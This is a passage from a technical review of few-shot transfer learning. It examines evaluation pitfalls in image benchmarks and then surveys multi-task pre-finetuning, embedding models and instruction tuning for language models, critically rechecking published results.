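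The main limit on all these numbers is the networks, which are small designs from 2016 to 2018, trained from random weights on images of 40 by 40 pixels. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports 91% to 95% on Omniglot, with 5 classes and 5 images each, using two large general-purpose image encoders: CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions, and DINO, trained without labels. Such high accuracy leaves less room for a 33-point gain. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the pre-trained model mattered more than the method of adapting it. Across ten datasets, average accuracy ranged from 68.9% for an older network trained on about a million images to 85.3% for DINOv2, trained on 142 million. With one encoder held fixed, eight ways of fine-tuning it gave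 accuracies between 81.0% and 82.3%. The experiment of Galan-Cuenca and colleagues is good evidence that the choice of source data can change a benchmark's result, but its 9.66-point figure should not be applied to large encoders.

### Labels used for tuning

Developers choose some of a model's training settings themselves, such as the learning rate and the length of training. They usually try several values and keep whichever scores best on a validation set of labelled examples held out from training. In a few-shot problem, these extra labels are not supposed to be available.

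Validation images can far outnumber the support set. *LAMP* (2026) presents a method for adapting CLIP with 4 images per class. On EuroSAT, which has ten classes of satellite images, that makes 40 training images, but the full validation set has 5,400. With all 5,400 available for tuning, the method beat its baseline by 5.3 and 6.7 points on two encoders. The paper also reports a test with one validation image per class, where the tuning procedure fell back on the baseline in 19 of 20 cases. The gain for a user with 40 or 50 labels was therefore close to zero.

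Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) had already made this criticism in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. They distinguished "tuned" few-shot learning, which uses a large validation set, from "true" few-shot learning, in which the same few examples must serve for both training and choosing the settings. They gave language models five examples of a task and chose among about a dozen prompt wordings by cross-validation, which holds out each example in turn and predicts it from the others. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 32 examples with a method called ADAPET. It averaged 77.2 over eight language tasks with the best settings, 73.9 with an average setting and 73.0 with settings chosen by cross-validation. An older method, PET, had a published score of 74.1, so the ranking of the two methods depended on the validation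 labels.

Perez and colleagues also describe a third setting, in which the developer tunes hyperparameters on other datasets before seeing the target. This suits multi-task pre-training, because the developer can hold back a few source tasks for tuning. But it works only partly. Luo and colleagues found that the best hyperparameters for DINOv2 differed between datasets, and even between ten 1-shot tasks drawn from EuroSAT, where the best learning rate for the encoder varied 25-fold. They propose training with every combination in a fixed grid and averaging the outputs, which needs no extra labels. On 1-shot EuroSAT tasks this scored 70.2%, compared with 71.0% for the best single combination and 60.0% for the average one.

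The support set may be enough to choose a single hyperparameter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, studied methods that classify by a weighted mix of an image average and a text description of each class. Cross-validation on the support images chose a weight that scored within 0.9 points of the best weight chosen on the test set. Even that best weight scored 1.5 and 1.9 points lower on average than two linear classifiers that use no validation data.

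Validation labels raise the score of almost any model, and they help most when the model is sensitive to its settings. They therefore inflate the gain from pre-training if the pre-trained model is more sensitive than the alternative, and shrink it if the reverse is true.

### The best of several attempts

Reporting the highest test score from many settings or checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) overstates the result. Suppose a model's test scores vary randomly around 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 4 attempts averages about 82.1%, and the best of 20 about 83.7%. If the pre-trained model gets 20 attempts and the alternative gets 4, the pre-trained model will score about 1.7 points higher on average even when the two are equally good.

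Milder versions of this are current practice. *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection* (2026) sets each method's parameters for a dataset by the method's accuracy on the query set of one random episode, then keeps them fixed for the other episodes. This treats all methods alike, which is fair for ranking them, but a user would not have those query labels. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) makes the stricter assumption that no validation set exists for the task, so choosing a checkpoint is itself a research problem.

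Unequal tuning can change results far more than chance does. On a single 1-shot EuroSAT task, Luo and colleagues saw accuracy range from about 20% to more than 60% as they changed the learning rates, so a baseline run at a default setting could lose to almost any method. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading methods for adapting CLIP beat a plain linear classifier only after tuning on a large validation set for each task. Unequal tuning always favours whichever model was tuned more, usually the new one. Giving both models the same settings doesn't fully solve the problem, because the gain can depend on which settings they share, as it did for Meng and colleagues' permutation networks.

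### Too few support draws

With so few training images, accuracy depends on which ones the model gets. Agarwal and colleagues searched through 400 ordinary images per class for the support sets that gave the best and worst results. For one well-known method on CIFAR-FS, 5-way 1-shot accuracy averaged 70.8% with random support images, 87.7% with the best ones and 5.3% with the worst. The images looked normal to a human eye. Random sampling would almost never produce these extremes, but the ordinary spread is wide too. Luo and colleagues found that the 95% range for DINOv2 on a 1-shot EuroSAT task ran from below 50% to above 80%, and they note that many papers average over only three draws.

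If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points between support draws, an average over three draws has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{3}\approx5.8$ points, which is too large to reliably detect a 3-point gain. The gain is a difference between two such averages, so its standard error is even larger, about 8.2 points if each model gets its own draws. Reducing that to 1.5 points, so that a 3-point gain is two standard errors from zero, would take about 89 draws for each model.

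Testing both models on the same draws helps, since an unlucky support set tends to hurt both. Lafargue and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.675 between the scores of two methods across tasks made from photographs of traffic signs. At that correlation, 29 draws would be enough in the example.

Published gains from small experiments will tend to be too high because researchers are more likely to publish a lucky result than an unlucky one. Using few draws does not by itself bias the gain in either direction.

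### Error bars that reuse the same images

Many papers average over 600 episodes and report an error of about half a point, but those episodes often share images. The test portion of DTD, a dataset of photographed textures, has 840 images, and a 5-way episode with 5 support and 15 query images per class uses 100 of them. In 600 episodes, each image appears about 71 times on average. Without reusing images, the test portion yields only eight episodes.

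For a linear classifier on CLIP features, Lafargue and colleagues computed a 95% interval of ±0.52 points when test images were reused across episodes and ±4.50 when they were not. The narrow interval only reflects the variation from drawing new episodes from the same 840 images, so a user who will photograph new textures needs the wide one. The effect depends on the size of the dataset. On one with 7.7 million test drawings, the interval with reuse was the wider of the two, because 600 episodes used only a small fraction of the images.

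Paired comparisons recover some of the lost precision. Lafargue and colleagues compared pairs of methods 135 times without reusing images. They could identify a winner in 57 cases by checking whether the confidence intervals overlapped, and in 94 by measuring the difference in accuracy on each shared episode. In one case on the traffic signs, the usual test, which reuses images, had given the opposite winner.

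Reusing images makes a gain look more certain without making it larger. Luo and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, on 6,000 tasks. The difference was 0.85 points, with a p-value of about one in a million.

### Overlap between source and target

Researchers can include target data in pre-training without noticing. For example, some studies treat miniImageNet and tieredImageNet as different domains, although both benchmarks come from the larger ImageNet collection. Such overlap is hard to check for with large encoders. Li and colleagues cite work showing that CLIP's training data leaks information about the classes in its benchmarks.

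Overlap between pre-training and test data raises a model's score. If both models in a comparison start from the same encoder, the leak raises both scores and may leave too little room for a real gain to show. If only the multi-task model saw related data, the overlap counts towards its gain, which may or may not be a fault depending on the user's purpose.

### When an in-domain test is fair

Some users do have labelled data from related classes. A museum with thousands of labelled beetles may want to recognise a species of which it has three specimens, and a library that has transcribed one set of manuscripts may start on another with some unfamiliar letters. The usual benchmark suits these users, and the out-of-domain average would understate the performance they can expect. Perez and colleagues consider it legitimate to assume access to data from related tasks, provided that researchers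 state the assumption.

In-domain tests also isolate one difficulty. If a network fails on new characters in a familiar style of handwriting, the experimenter knows that the new classes are the problem, whereas a failure on medical scans could come from the new classes or from the unfamiliar kind of image. The out-of-domain average is also biased, because it includes sources that no sensible developer would choose, such as medical scans for a handwriting task. The objection from Galan-Cuenca and colleagues is strongest when an in-domain score is used to predict results for someone who has no related data. A paper can avoid the problem by reporting both scores, along with the score from a source chosen before anyone looked at the target results.

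### Questions to ask about a reported gain

- How many labelled target examples did the developers use in total, including those for validation?
- What did the alternative model start from, and did the developers tune it as hard as the pre-trained one?
- Is the score from a checkpoint chosen in advance, or the best of several on the test data?
- How many support draws are behind the average? Did both models get the same ones?
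- Does the error bar allow for new images, or only for new episodes made from the same images?
- Do the source and target data share a dataset, a parent collection or near-identical classes, and would the intended user have such data?
- If there were several possible sources, who picked the one reported, and when?
- Where people run or score the trials, as with robots, did they know which model they were testing?

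## Language encoders trained on dozens of labelled datasets

Text researchers almost always start from an encoder pre-trained on a large amount of raw text, so they want to know what labelled source tasks add. Liu and colleagues trained BERT further on nine labelled tasks and compared this multi-task model with a control that had the same encoder and new heads but skipped the multi-task stage. On RTE, a small inference dataset, the control scored 72.0 and the multi-task model 83.4. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, BERT scored 90.5, the control 96.1 and the multi-task model 97.4. Most of the improvement on QNLI therefore came from the new head, which ranked candidate sentences against each other instead of judging each one separately. RTE and QNLI were both among the nine source tasks, and both tests used the full training sets.

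### Muppet: about fifty datasets at once

Aghajanyan and colleagues introduced pre-finetuning in 2021, using about five times as many datasets as Liu and colleagues. Their collection held 4.8 million labelled examples, more than half of them from 26 classification datasets and the rest from reading comprehension, commonsense questions and summarisation. They started from two self-supervised models: RoBERTa, a text encoder similar to BERT, and BART, which can also generate text.

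Training on so many tasks was unstable, and several choices in the method address this. Each of 64 processors draws a batch from the pool of datasets and computes how the weights should change. The model then takes one step in the average direction, so each step combines updates from many tasks. In a comparison on 35 datasets, this worked better than using one dataset per step or training on the datasets one after another. Aghajanyan and colleagues also divided each loss by the logarithm of the number of possible answers. They left the datasets at their natural sizes because resampling led to overfitting. All the commonsense datasets shared one head, as did all the reading comprehension datasets, because separate heads overfitted badly.

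The table shows accuracy for the smaller version of RoBERTa on six targets, in order of size:

| Target | Training examples | RoBERTa | With pre-finetuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 2,500 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 9.1 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 3,700 | 90.2 | 91.7 | 1.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 67,000 | 94.8 | 96.7 | 1.9 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 108,000 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 0.5 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 364,000 | 91.9 | 91.9 | 0.0 |
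| MNLI (inference) | 393,000 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 0.5 |

The gain is large on the smallest dataset and close to zero on the largest ones, which fits the linear model. But all six targets were also source datasets, so fine-tuning reused examples the model had already trained on. The sources also include MNLI, a much larger dataset related to RTE. With the larger RoBERTa, the RTE gain was 4.7 points. BART's scores fell on all three commonsense targets, in one case from 84.1 to 75.9, although Aghajanyan and colleagues describe the gains as across the board.

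A fairer test of transfer uses datasets outside the training collection. On classifying news articles as extremely partisan or not, multi-task training raised the smaller RoBERTa's score from 84.2 to 85.8 and the larger one's from 90.4 to 92.5. BART also improved at summarising scientific papers, medical articles and patents. On the medical articles, its score for word overlap with a human summary rose from 39.9 to 45.1.

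Three further targets involved grammatical analysis, which none of the four source families covered. The smaller RoBERTa gained 2.1 points on splitting sentences into phrases, but lost 0.6 on parsing and 0.5 on labelling parts of speech. The larger RoBERTa and BART improved on all three. Because the scores have no error bars, the two small drops are weak evidence of harm, but they contradict the researchers' statement that pre-finetuned models did better on every type of task and dataset.

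To test how many datasets are enough, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained seven versions of the smaller RoBERTa, six on collections of 10 to 40 datasets and the seventh on all the datasets. They then fine-tuned each version on five targets. Accuracy on RTE rose steadily with the number of datasets. On the other four targets, versions trained on fewer than about 15 datasets did worse than plain RoBERTa, and accuracy improved roughly linearly beyond that. The turning point was between 10 and 25 datasets, depending on the target.

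The evidence for this threshold is thin, though later work often cites it. Each collection contained all the smaller ones, so the experiment tested only one order of adding datasets, and the initial dip may reflect which ten came first. Every collection also included the target tasks, so that no version gained an advantage from having them added later. The experiment therefore measures whether more datasets help a task already in the training collection, not an unseen one.

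Aghajanyan and colleagues tested sample efficiency by fine-tuning every version on between 10% and 100% of QNLI and of CoLA, the grammar dataset. Versions pre-trained on 34 to 40 datasets reached high accuracy with much less target data than plain RoBERTa. But 10% of QNLI is about 10,800 examples and 10% of CoLA is about 850, so even the smallest samples were larger than a few-shot support set. QNLI is also a poor choice of unseen target because it is a rewritten version of SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset that was in every collection. The researchers describe both targets as held out, although both appear in their list of source datasets.

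### The number of datasets or the kind

Padmakumar, Lausen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Task Transferability in Large-Scale Multi-Task Learning*, asked whether a few well-chosen sources could do as well as many. They sorted 29 source datasets into three groups by the form of the answer:

- **Sequence labelling** (15 datasets, 225,000 examples): the model marks each word, for example as part of a person's name.
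- **Classification** (8 datasets, 944,000 examples): the model gives one label to the whole text.
- **Question answering** (6 datasets, 436,000 examples): the model marks the answer in a passage.

They pre-finetuned XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on every combination of the groups. For each of 12 unseen targets, four per group, they then gave each encoder a new head and fine-tuned it on the target's full training set. The scores are averages over five random seeds.

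| Source groups | Labelling targets | Classification targets | Question-answering targets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 68.1 | 56.7 | 68.3 |
| Labelling | 80.8 | 67.4 | 45.2 | 64.5 |
| Classification | 72.4 | 71.4 | 61.1 | 68.3 |
| Question answering | 78.7 | 63.2 | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| Labelling + classification | 79.5 | 70.4 | 57.6 | 69.1 |
| Labelling + question answering | 80.2 | 70.1 | 75.5 | 75.6 |
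| Classification + question answering | 77.4 | 70.1 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| All three | 80.8 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 76.5 |

With all 29 datasets, the average rises by 8.2 points, from 68.3 to 76.5. The gain is 0.6 points on labelling, 4.9 on classification and 19.0 on question answering (computed before rounding). More than three quarters of the improvement comes from the four question-answering targets.

Three of those four are closely related to the source data. The question-answering sources come from a collection called MRQA, which includes SQuAD and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Adversarial SQuAD, which adds a misleading sentence to each passage, and the English part of XQuAD-R both reuse SQuAD questions. QED adds explanations to examples from Natural Questions. The fourth, SubjQA, contains questions about opinions in book reviews.

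| Target | Related source | No source tasks | All 29 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD | SQuAD | 47.1 | 81.8 | 34.8 |
| XQuAD-R (English) | SQuAD | 63.5 | 80.2 | 16.6 |
| QED | Natural Questions | 37.8 | 76.3 | 38.5 |
| SubjQA (books) | none | 60.9 | 62.9 | 2.0 |

Padmakumar and colleagues put the large differences down to adversarial SQuAD and QED being challenge sets, but the overlap with the sources looks like at least as good an explanation. Over the other nine targets, the average gain is about 2.7 points, a third of the headline figure. (The individual scores also don't quite match the group averages. They give a question-answering baseline of 52.3 instead of 56.7, which would make the gain in that group 23 points.)

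Pre-finetuning on some groups of datasets lowered scores on other kinds of task. Labelling datasets cut the question-answering average from 56.7 to 45.2, and the score on adversarial SQuAD fell by more than half. Classification datasets, which had the most examples of any group, cut the labelling average by nearly 8 points. Fine-tuning on the full target data did not reverse these losses.

These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold of 15. Training on only the six question-answering datasets worked nearly as well on question-answering targets as training on all 29 (75.3 against 75.7), and took less than half the computing time per pass through the data. The 15 labelling datasets helped only with labelling, and only slightly. A developer can therefore pick a small related group if the target is known, but is otherwise better off using all the datasets. Training on all three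 groups also reduced the standard deviation between seeds from 2.7 points to 0.9 on average. Padmakumar and colleagues left out the loss scaling that Aghajanyan and colleagues recommend, because their early runs did better without it.

### Mixing labelled tasks into the first stage

Labelled tasks can also go into the first stage, alongside the raw text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the Google paper that introduced the model T5, tested this. T5 treats every task as turning one text into another, so it needs no separate heads. Instruction tuning later built on the same format. The researchers compared several kinds of first stage, each with the same number of training steps, then fine-tuned each version on the target task's full training data. The GLUE and SuperGLUE scores in the table are averages over collections of English-understanding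 tasks.

| First stage | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text only | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| Raw text and all labelled tasks | 83.1 | 80.3 | 71.0 |
| Raw text and all labelled tasks except the target | 82.0 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| Labelled tasks only | 79.9 | 77.4 | 65.4 |

Adding labelled tasks gained essentially nothing, whether or not the target task was among them. Training on labelled tasks without raw text did clearly worse on these benchmarks. In this design labelled examples replace some of the raw text, whereas pre-finetuning adds them afterwards as extra training. The T5 experiments were therefore a harder test, because labelled examples had to help more than the text they replaced.

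Aghajanyan and colleagues blamed the result on scale, since T5 had used only around a dozen datasets. Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *ExT5*, then tried the same design with 107 datasets and 18 million labelled examples. They also compared it with pre-finetuning on the same collection. The smallest version of their model scored as follows on SuperGLUE, after fine-tuning on the full training sets:

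- 76.1 with raw text only
- 78.1 with raw text, then pre-finetuning on the 107 datasets
- 79.9 with raw text and the 107 datasets mixed from the start

The mixed version used no more computation than the baseline, while pre-finetuning used about a sixth more. Aribandi and colleagues suggest that a separate second stage may make the model forget part of what it learned from raw text, which is plausible, but they did not test this directly.

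The SuperGLUE tasks were among the 107 datasets, so these scores show a benefit for tasks the model had already trained on. Some of the largest gains were on the tasks with the smallest datasets. On COPA, which has 400 training examples and asks the model to choose the likelier cause or effect of an event, accuracy rose from 60 to 73, while it barely changed on BoolQ, which has more than 9,000. COPA's validation set contains only 100 questions, so the gain is 13 more correct answers.

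Aribandi and colleagues also tested the small model on targets outside their collection. Its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 26.5 to 36.4, while translation improved by at most 0.9 points and recognising names in text by 0.8. As in the experiments of Padmakumar and colleagues, the largest gain was on the target most like the sources. ARC resembles the many question-answering datasets in the collection, which has nothing closely resembling the other targets.

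Aribandi and colleagues tested whether a selected subset of their 107 datasets could work better than using them all. They fine-tuned models on pairs of task families, such as summarisation with inference, and found that 21 of the 56 results were worse than training within one family on the same amount of data. They then combined 48 datasets from the four most promising families. This mixture scored 76.4 on SuperGLUE, compared with an average of 77.0 for random selections of 55 datasets and 79.9 for all 107. Harm between tasks during fine-tuning was therefore a poor guide to which datasets would help in pre-training. The advantage of using more datasets was much weaker with small batches.

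The gain on SuperGLUE shrank as the model grew, from 3.8 points at the smallest size to 2.0, 0.7 and finally 0.4 points at 11 billion parameters. The largest model already scored 90.2 without the labelled tasks, so it had less room to improve. It may also have learned from raw text much of what the smaller models learned from the labels.

### Tests with a few hundred target examples

Most of these experiments trained the model on all the available target data. Some target datasets are small, but the results on them are noisy. In the experiments of Padmakumar and colleagues, pre-finetuning on all 29 datasets raised the score on COPA by 5.2 points, but only to 57.3, where random guessing would score 50. On CB, an inference dataset with 250 training examples, the gain of 3.2 points was smaller than the baseline's standard deviation across seeds.

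Liu and colleagues found a much clearer effect on SNLI, an inference dataset with sentences from image captions. With 549 training examples, BERT reached 52.5% accuracy and their multi-task model 82.1%. The multi-task model had already trained on MNLI, which uses the same three answers, so it mostly had to adjust to a new kind of sentence. *SMART* (2019) introduced a more careful way of fine-tuning, which added 0.6 points to the multi-task model's accuracy at 549 examples, compared with the 29.6 points that came from the source tasks. With a thousand times as many SNLI examples, the multi-task model reached 91.5%.

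A test in finance is closer to the law firm's situation. Ni, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Aggregating Multiple Skills with Multi-Task Learning Work?*, started from FinBERT, a version of BERT adapted to financial text. They pre-finetuned it on six financial datasets, each with about 700 to 7,000 training examples. For each unseen target task, they used 400 examples for training and 400 for validation. One target task was to classify tweets about shares as positive or negative. The other was to predict which of seven size ranges a number in a market comment or news headline belongs to.

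| Unseen target | FinBERT | With six source datasets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets (accuracy) | 58.3 ± 4.0 | 62.4 ± 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Numbers in market comments (F1) | 18.3 ± 1.1 | 20.8 ± 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Numbers in headlines (F1) | 14.3 ± 2.5 | 20.6 ± 2.8 | 6.3 |

F1 is a score out of 100 that counts all seven ranges equally. The gains on numbers are large compared with the variation between runs, but the gain on tweets is not. All the scores are still low, and none of the models would be much use in practice. The validation examples also double the number of labels a user would need. Still, six related datasets were enough to help, which is further evidence against a general minimum of 15.

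### Embedding models in 2026

Newer work often concerns text-embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that a search engine can compare them. Developers now routinely pre-finetune these models, so the practical question has become whether a second round, on a small collection from one specialised field, helps a model that has already had broad training.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *REZE* with four embedding models of 0.1 to 0.6 billion parameters and benchmarks for finance, programming and chemistry. They pre-finetuned each model on all the datasets in a field except the target, then fine-tuned it on 100, 500 or 1,000 target examples. The training pulls together the vectors of matching texts, such as a question and its answer, and pushes apart those of texts that don't match. The table shows the change, in points out of 100, compared with fine-tuning directly on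 the target. Each row covers 12 combinations of model and field.

| Target examples | Plain pre-finetuning: wins | Average change | With REZE: wins | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 of 12 | −6.1 | 10 of 12 | +4.8 |
| 500 | 2 of 12 | −6.4 | 10 of 12 | +1.9 |
| 1,000 | 5 of 12 | −4.4 | 11 of 12 | +2.5 |

Plain pre-finetuning usually hurt performance, including at 100 examples, where the older experiments suggest it should help most. It hurt even when the source data included a task closely related to the target. For example, the benchmark includes two financial question collections, FiQA and HC3, as both search and ranking tasks. With the ranking version as the target and 100 examples, all four models did worse after pre-finetuning.

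Lee and colleagues blame conflicts between different types of task. That explanation fits the programming benchmark poorly, because all six of its datasets are search tasks, yet the average loss at 100 examples was largest there. Qwen3-Embedding's score fell from 40.2 to 12.1. The training settings may be partly responsible, since the researchers used the same learning rate for every model and batches of only eight pairs. They acknowledge that the small batches may have affected the results.

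Their method, REZE, limits how far the model can drift from its starting point. Before training, they run the original model on the source data and look for directions in which the datasets' average vectors are unusually far apart. Such directions probably reflect a text's source dataset more than its meaning. They shift the outlying datasets towards the middle along those directions, then add a penalty during pre-finetuning that keeps the model's vectors close to the adjusted ones. With this penalty, pre-finetuning beat direct fine-tuning in 31 of 36 cases, and the average gain was largest with 100 examples.

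Lee and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by comparing scores on the same three benchmarks, so the gains they report are probably somewhat too high. But the gap of about 11 points between the two kinds of pre-finetuning at 100 examples seems too large to come from tuning the penalty alone. They could not test the method on law because they found no open benchmark that was both specialised enough and practical to train on.

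## Instruction tuning: better prompting, worse few-shot fine-tuning

Instruction tuning uses the same text-to-text format as T5, so there are no separate heads, and adds a description of each task to the input. A training example for sentiment might consist of the sentence "Decide whether this review is positive or negative", a review, and the answer "positive". A summarisation example has a different instruction and a longer answer. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Multi-Task Transfer Matters During Instruction-Tuning*, write the objective as

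$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{k\sim P(K)}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in S_k}\bigl[\ell\bigl(F_\theta(r_k;x),\,y\bigr)\bigr]\Bigr]$$

$F_\theta$ is the language model, $S_k$ is the set of labelled examples for task $k$, and $P(K)$ determines how often each task comes up in training. The description $r_k$ can be an instruction, a few solved examples, or both. Without $r_k$, this would be the joint loss from the first section, so instruction tuning is a form of multi-task pre-training. T0 and FLAN were early instruction-tuned models.

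The law firm can now use its 32 labelled clauses for in-context learning or for fine-tuning. With in-context learning, the model must process the examples again for every new clause, while a fine-tuned model no longer needs them. Instruction tuning directly trains the model to learn in context, because $r_k$ often contains solved examples, but it doesn't directly train the model to be fine-tuned.

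### CrossFit: fine-tuning on held-out tasks

Ye, Lin and Ren (2021), in *CROSSFIT*, ran an early test of few-shot fine-tuning across many kinds of text task. They converted 160 datasets to a text-to-text format, with field names such as "premise:" in the input but no instructions. They trained BART-Base, a self-supervised model with 139 million parameters, on some of the tasks, then fine-tuned it on each test task. They compared this with fine-tuning BART-Base directly on the test task. Classification tasks had 16 training examples per class, and other tasks had 32 in total. Each task also had an equally large validation set for tuning, so a user would need twice as many labels as the training set contains.

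The researchers compared multi-task training with three forms of meta-learning. MAML adapts a copy of the model to a few examples of a source task, then adjusts the original weights so that the adapted copy does better on other examples of that task. The other two, first-order MAML and Reptile, approximate this with less computation. The table shows the relative gain averaged across test tasks. For example, a rise from 50 to 70 on one task (+40%) and a fall from 40 to 30 on another (−25%) average to +7.5%.

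| Source tasks | Test tasks | Multi-task | Best of three meta-learning methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 at random | 20 at random | 35.1% | 28.5% |
| 45 classification | 10 classification | 11.7% | 13.4% |
| 23 classification, 22 other | the same 10 | 11.8% | 14.3% |
| 45 non-classification | the same 10 | 11.9% | 14.1% |
| 57 classification, no inference | 8 inference | 16.9% | 14.5% |
| 61 classification, no paraphrase | 4 paraphrase | 18.2% | 21.6% |
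| 42 question answering, no reading comprehension | 9 reading comprehension | 32.8% | 28.9% |
| 29 question answering, no multiple choice | 22 multiple choice | 12.2% | 7.7% |

Training on source tasks helped on average in all eight partitions. Plain multi-task training beat MAML in every partition and beat all three meta-learning methods in four. Memory limits restricted MAML to one adaptation step per source task, which may have hurt its performance.

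In CrossFit, training on 45 classification tasks gave the same gain on new classification tasks as training on 45 tasks of other types. By contrast, Padmakumar and colleagues found that question-answering targets gained almost entirely from question-answering sources, but several of their targets reused questions from the source datasets. Gains on individual CrossFit tasks did depend on the source tasks, but in no consistent direction. RACE-High, a set of school reading questions, gained 26.7% after training on the 120 random tasks and 7.3% after training on question-answering tasks without multiple choice. The ARC science questions gained 1.3% and 6.5% respectively.

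The 35% in the first row looks larger than it is, because relative gains are biggest where the starting score is low. *Few-shot Adaptation Works with UnpredicTable Data* (2022), a study of tasks made from web tables, reran this partition and lists the raw scores. On one question-analysis task, multi-task training raised the score from 2.3 to 4.8, which counts as a gain of 109%. On Yelp reviews it rose from 40.6 to 93.5. Over all 20 tasks, the listed scores average 46.7 without source training and 55.0 with it, a gain of about 8 points. (The paper prints the second average as 49.1, which doesn't match its own list.)

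Over all methods and partitions, 51% of test results improved by more than 5% and 13% got worse by more than 5%. The tasks that got worse included the grammar dataset CoLA and one that involves splitting web domain names into words. Ye and colleagues suspect that training on the source tasks overwrote skills BART had learned by repairing corrupted text, which both tasks resemble. Using eight times as many examples per source task raised the average gain by only 4 points.

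### The 2024 test

Mueller and colleagues asked whether instruction tuning makes a model easier to fine-tune on new tasks. They started from a version of T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, that had been pre-trained only on raw web text and then on next-word prediction. They instruction-tuned it for about 300,000 steps on 619 English tasks in 58 categories from *Super-NaturalInstructions*. The test set had 93 tasks from 11 categories not used in training, such as writing titles, completing word analogies and working out what a pronoun refers to.

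For each test task, they fine-tuned both the pre-trained model and its instruction-tuned version on 0 to 40 examples. They trained only the weights added by LoRA and scored the answers on 100 further examples. The pre-trained model adapted faster and reached higher scores, even when the instruction-tuned model also had three solved examples in its input, as it had during training. Yet instruction tuning clearly improved in-context learning on the same tasks.

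The result seems to contradict Aghajanyan et al. and Aribandi et al., who found that multi-task training helps later fine-tuning. But their main gains were on tasks already included in the multi-task training, while Mueller et al. tested new tasks.

In the instruction-tuned model, test tasks with a lower loss after fine-tuning on five examples also tended to have a lower loss with in-context learning (rank correlation 0.936). Some of this is unsurprising, because an easy task has a low loss with either method. Comparing two instruction-tuned models, one trained on at most 50 examples per task and the other on at most 5,000, is more informative because it shows how much each task's loss changed. Tasks on which the extra data hurt few-shot fine-tuning more also tended to be those on which it hurt in-context learning more (correlation 0.705).

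Both fine-tuning and in-context scores on new tasks fell as the researchers raised the limit on examples per task from 10 (6,190 in total) to 5,000 (about 1.5 million in total). They conclude that extra data makes the model forget general knowledge from pre-training. However, every model made three passes through its data, so the model with 10 examples per task trained for about 1,200 steps, while the model with up to 5,000 trained for about 300,000. The longer training, the larger datasets or both could have caused the drop.

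In the longest run, fine-tuning scores dropped sharply over the first 50,000 steps while in-context scores rose. After that, both improved until the end. Stopping at an earlier checkpoint would therefore not have helped this model, although stopping well before the first checkpoint, at 50,000 steps, might have.

In another run, the researchers added one step on raw web text after every three steps of instruction tuning. The text came from the original pre-training collection and contained no new instructions or labels. Fine-tuning scores fell much less, and in-context scores also improved. This supports the guess of Aribandi and colleagues that a separate labelled stage causes forgetting.

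### How far the 2024 result reaches

Mueller and colleagues tested one model size, one collection of tasks and one choice of held-out categories, and they say that testing larger models and other categories would make the conclusions firmer. They used Rouge-L, which measures the overlap between the model's words and a reference answer. Rouge-L suits titles but can mislead on other kinds of text. For example, "the lease is valid" and "the lease is void" share three of their four words but have opposite meanings.

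The fine-tuning method may matter more. The researchers trained the LoRA weights for five passes in batches of 32, so even 40 examples gave at most ten updates. An instruction-tuned model that adapts slowly at first could catch up with more training, and a different learning rate might suit it better. The experiment shows which model adapts better under a short, fixed procedure.

An earlier experiment with the same starting model gave the opposite result. Wu, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Continued Pretraining for Better Zero- and Few-Shot Promptability*, trained T5-Large on a collection of prompted tasks, following T0's recipe, and tested it on different types of task. They adapted the trained model with 16 examples by prompt tuning, which freezes the model and learns a few vectors that are added to its input or to every layer. The scores in the table are average relative gains over random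 guessing.

| T5-Large | Pre-trained only | After multi-task training |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt, no examples | −1.9 | 26.7 |
| 16 examples, vectors in the input | −1.5 | 23.1 |
| 16 examples, vectors in every layer | 2.3 | 32.6 |

The pre-trained model is hardly better than guessing in any row. Most of the multi-task model's advantage was there before it had any target examples, and the 16 examples added 5.9 points at best and took away 3.6 at worst. Prompt tuning probably changes too little of the model to teach it a task it cannot already attempt, while LoRA changes how every layer works. Both experiments may therefore be right, with instruction tuning helping when adaptation is very restricted and hurting when it can change more of the network. The experiments also differ in the number of passes through the examples (100 against 5) and in whether the input kept a written prompt,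 so the method of adaptation is only one possible explanation.

Wu, Logan and colleagues also tested meta-learning more fairly than CrossFit did, using several adaptation steps per source task. On T5-Large, the two meta-learning methods they tried scored about 33, level with ordinary multi-task training but below the 37.4 from multi-task training that included the learned vectors from the start.

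### Tasks from web tables

In-context learning depends on using the examples in the input, and a model can practise that on almost any material. A method called MetaICL does this by filling the input with $k$ solved examples of a source task and training the model to answer one more. It maximises

$$\log P(y_{k+1}\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_k,y_k,x_{k+1})$$

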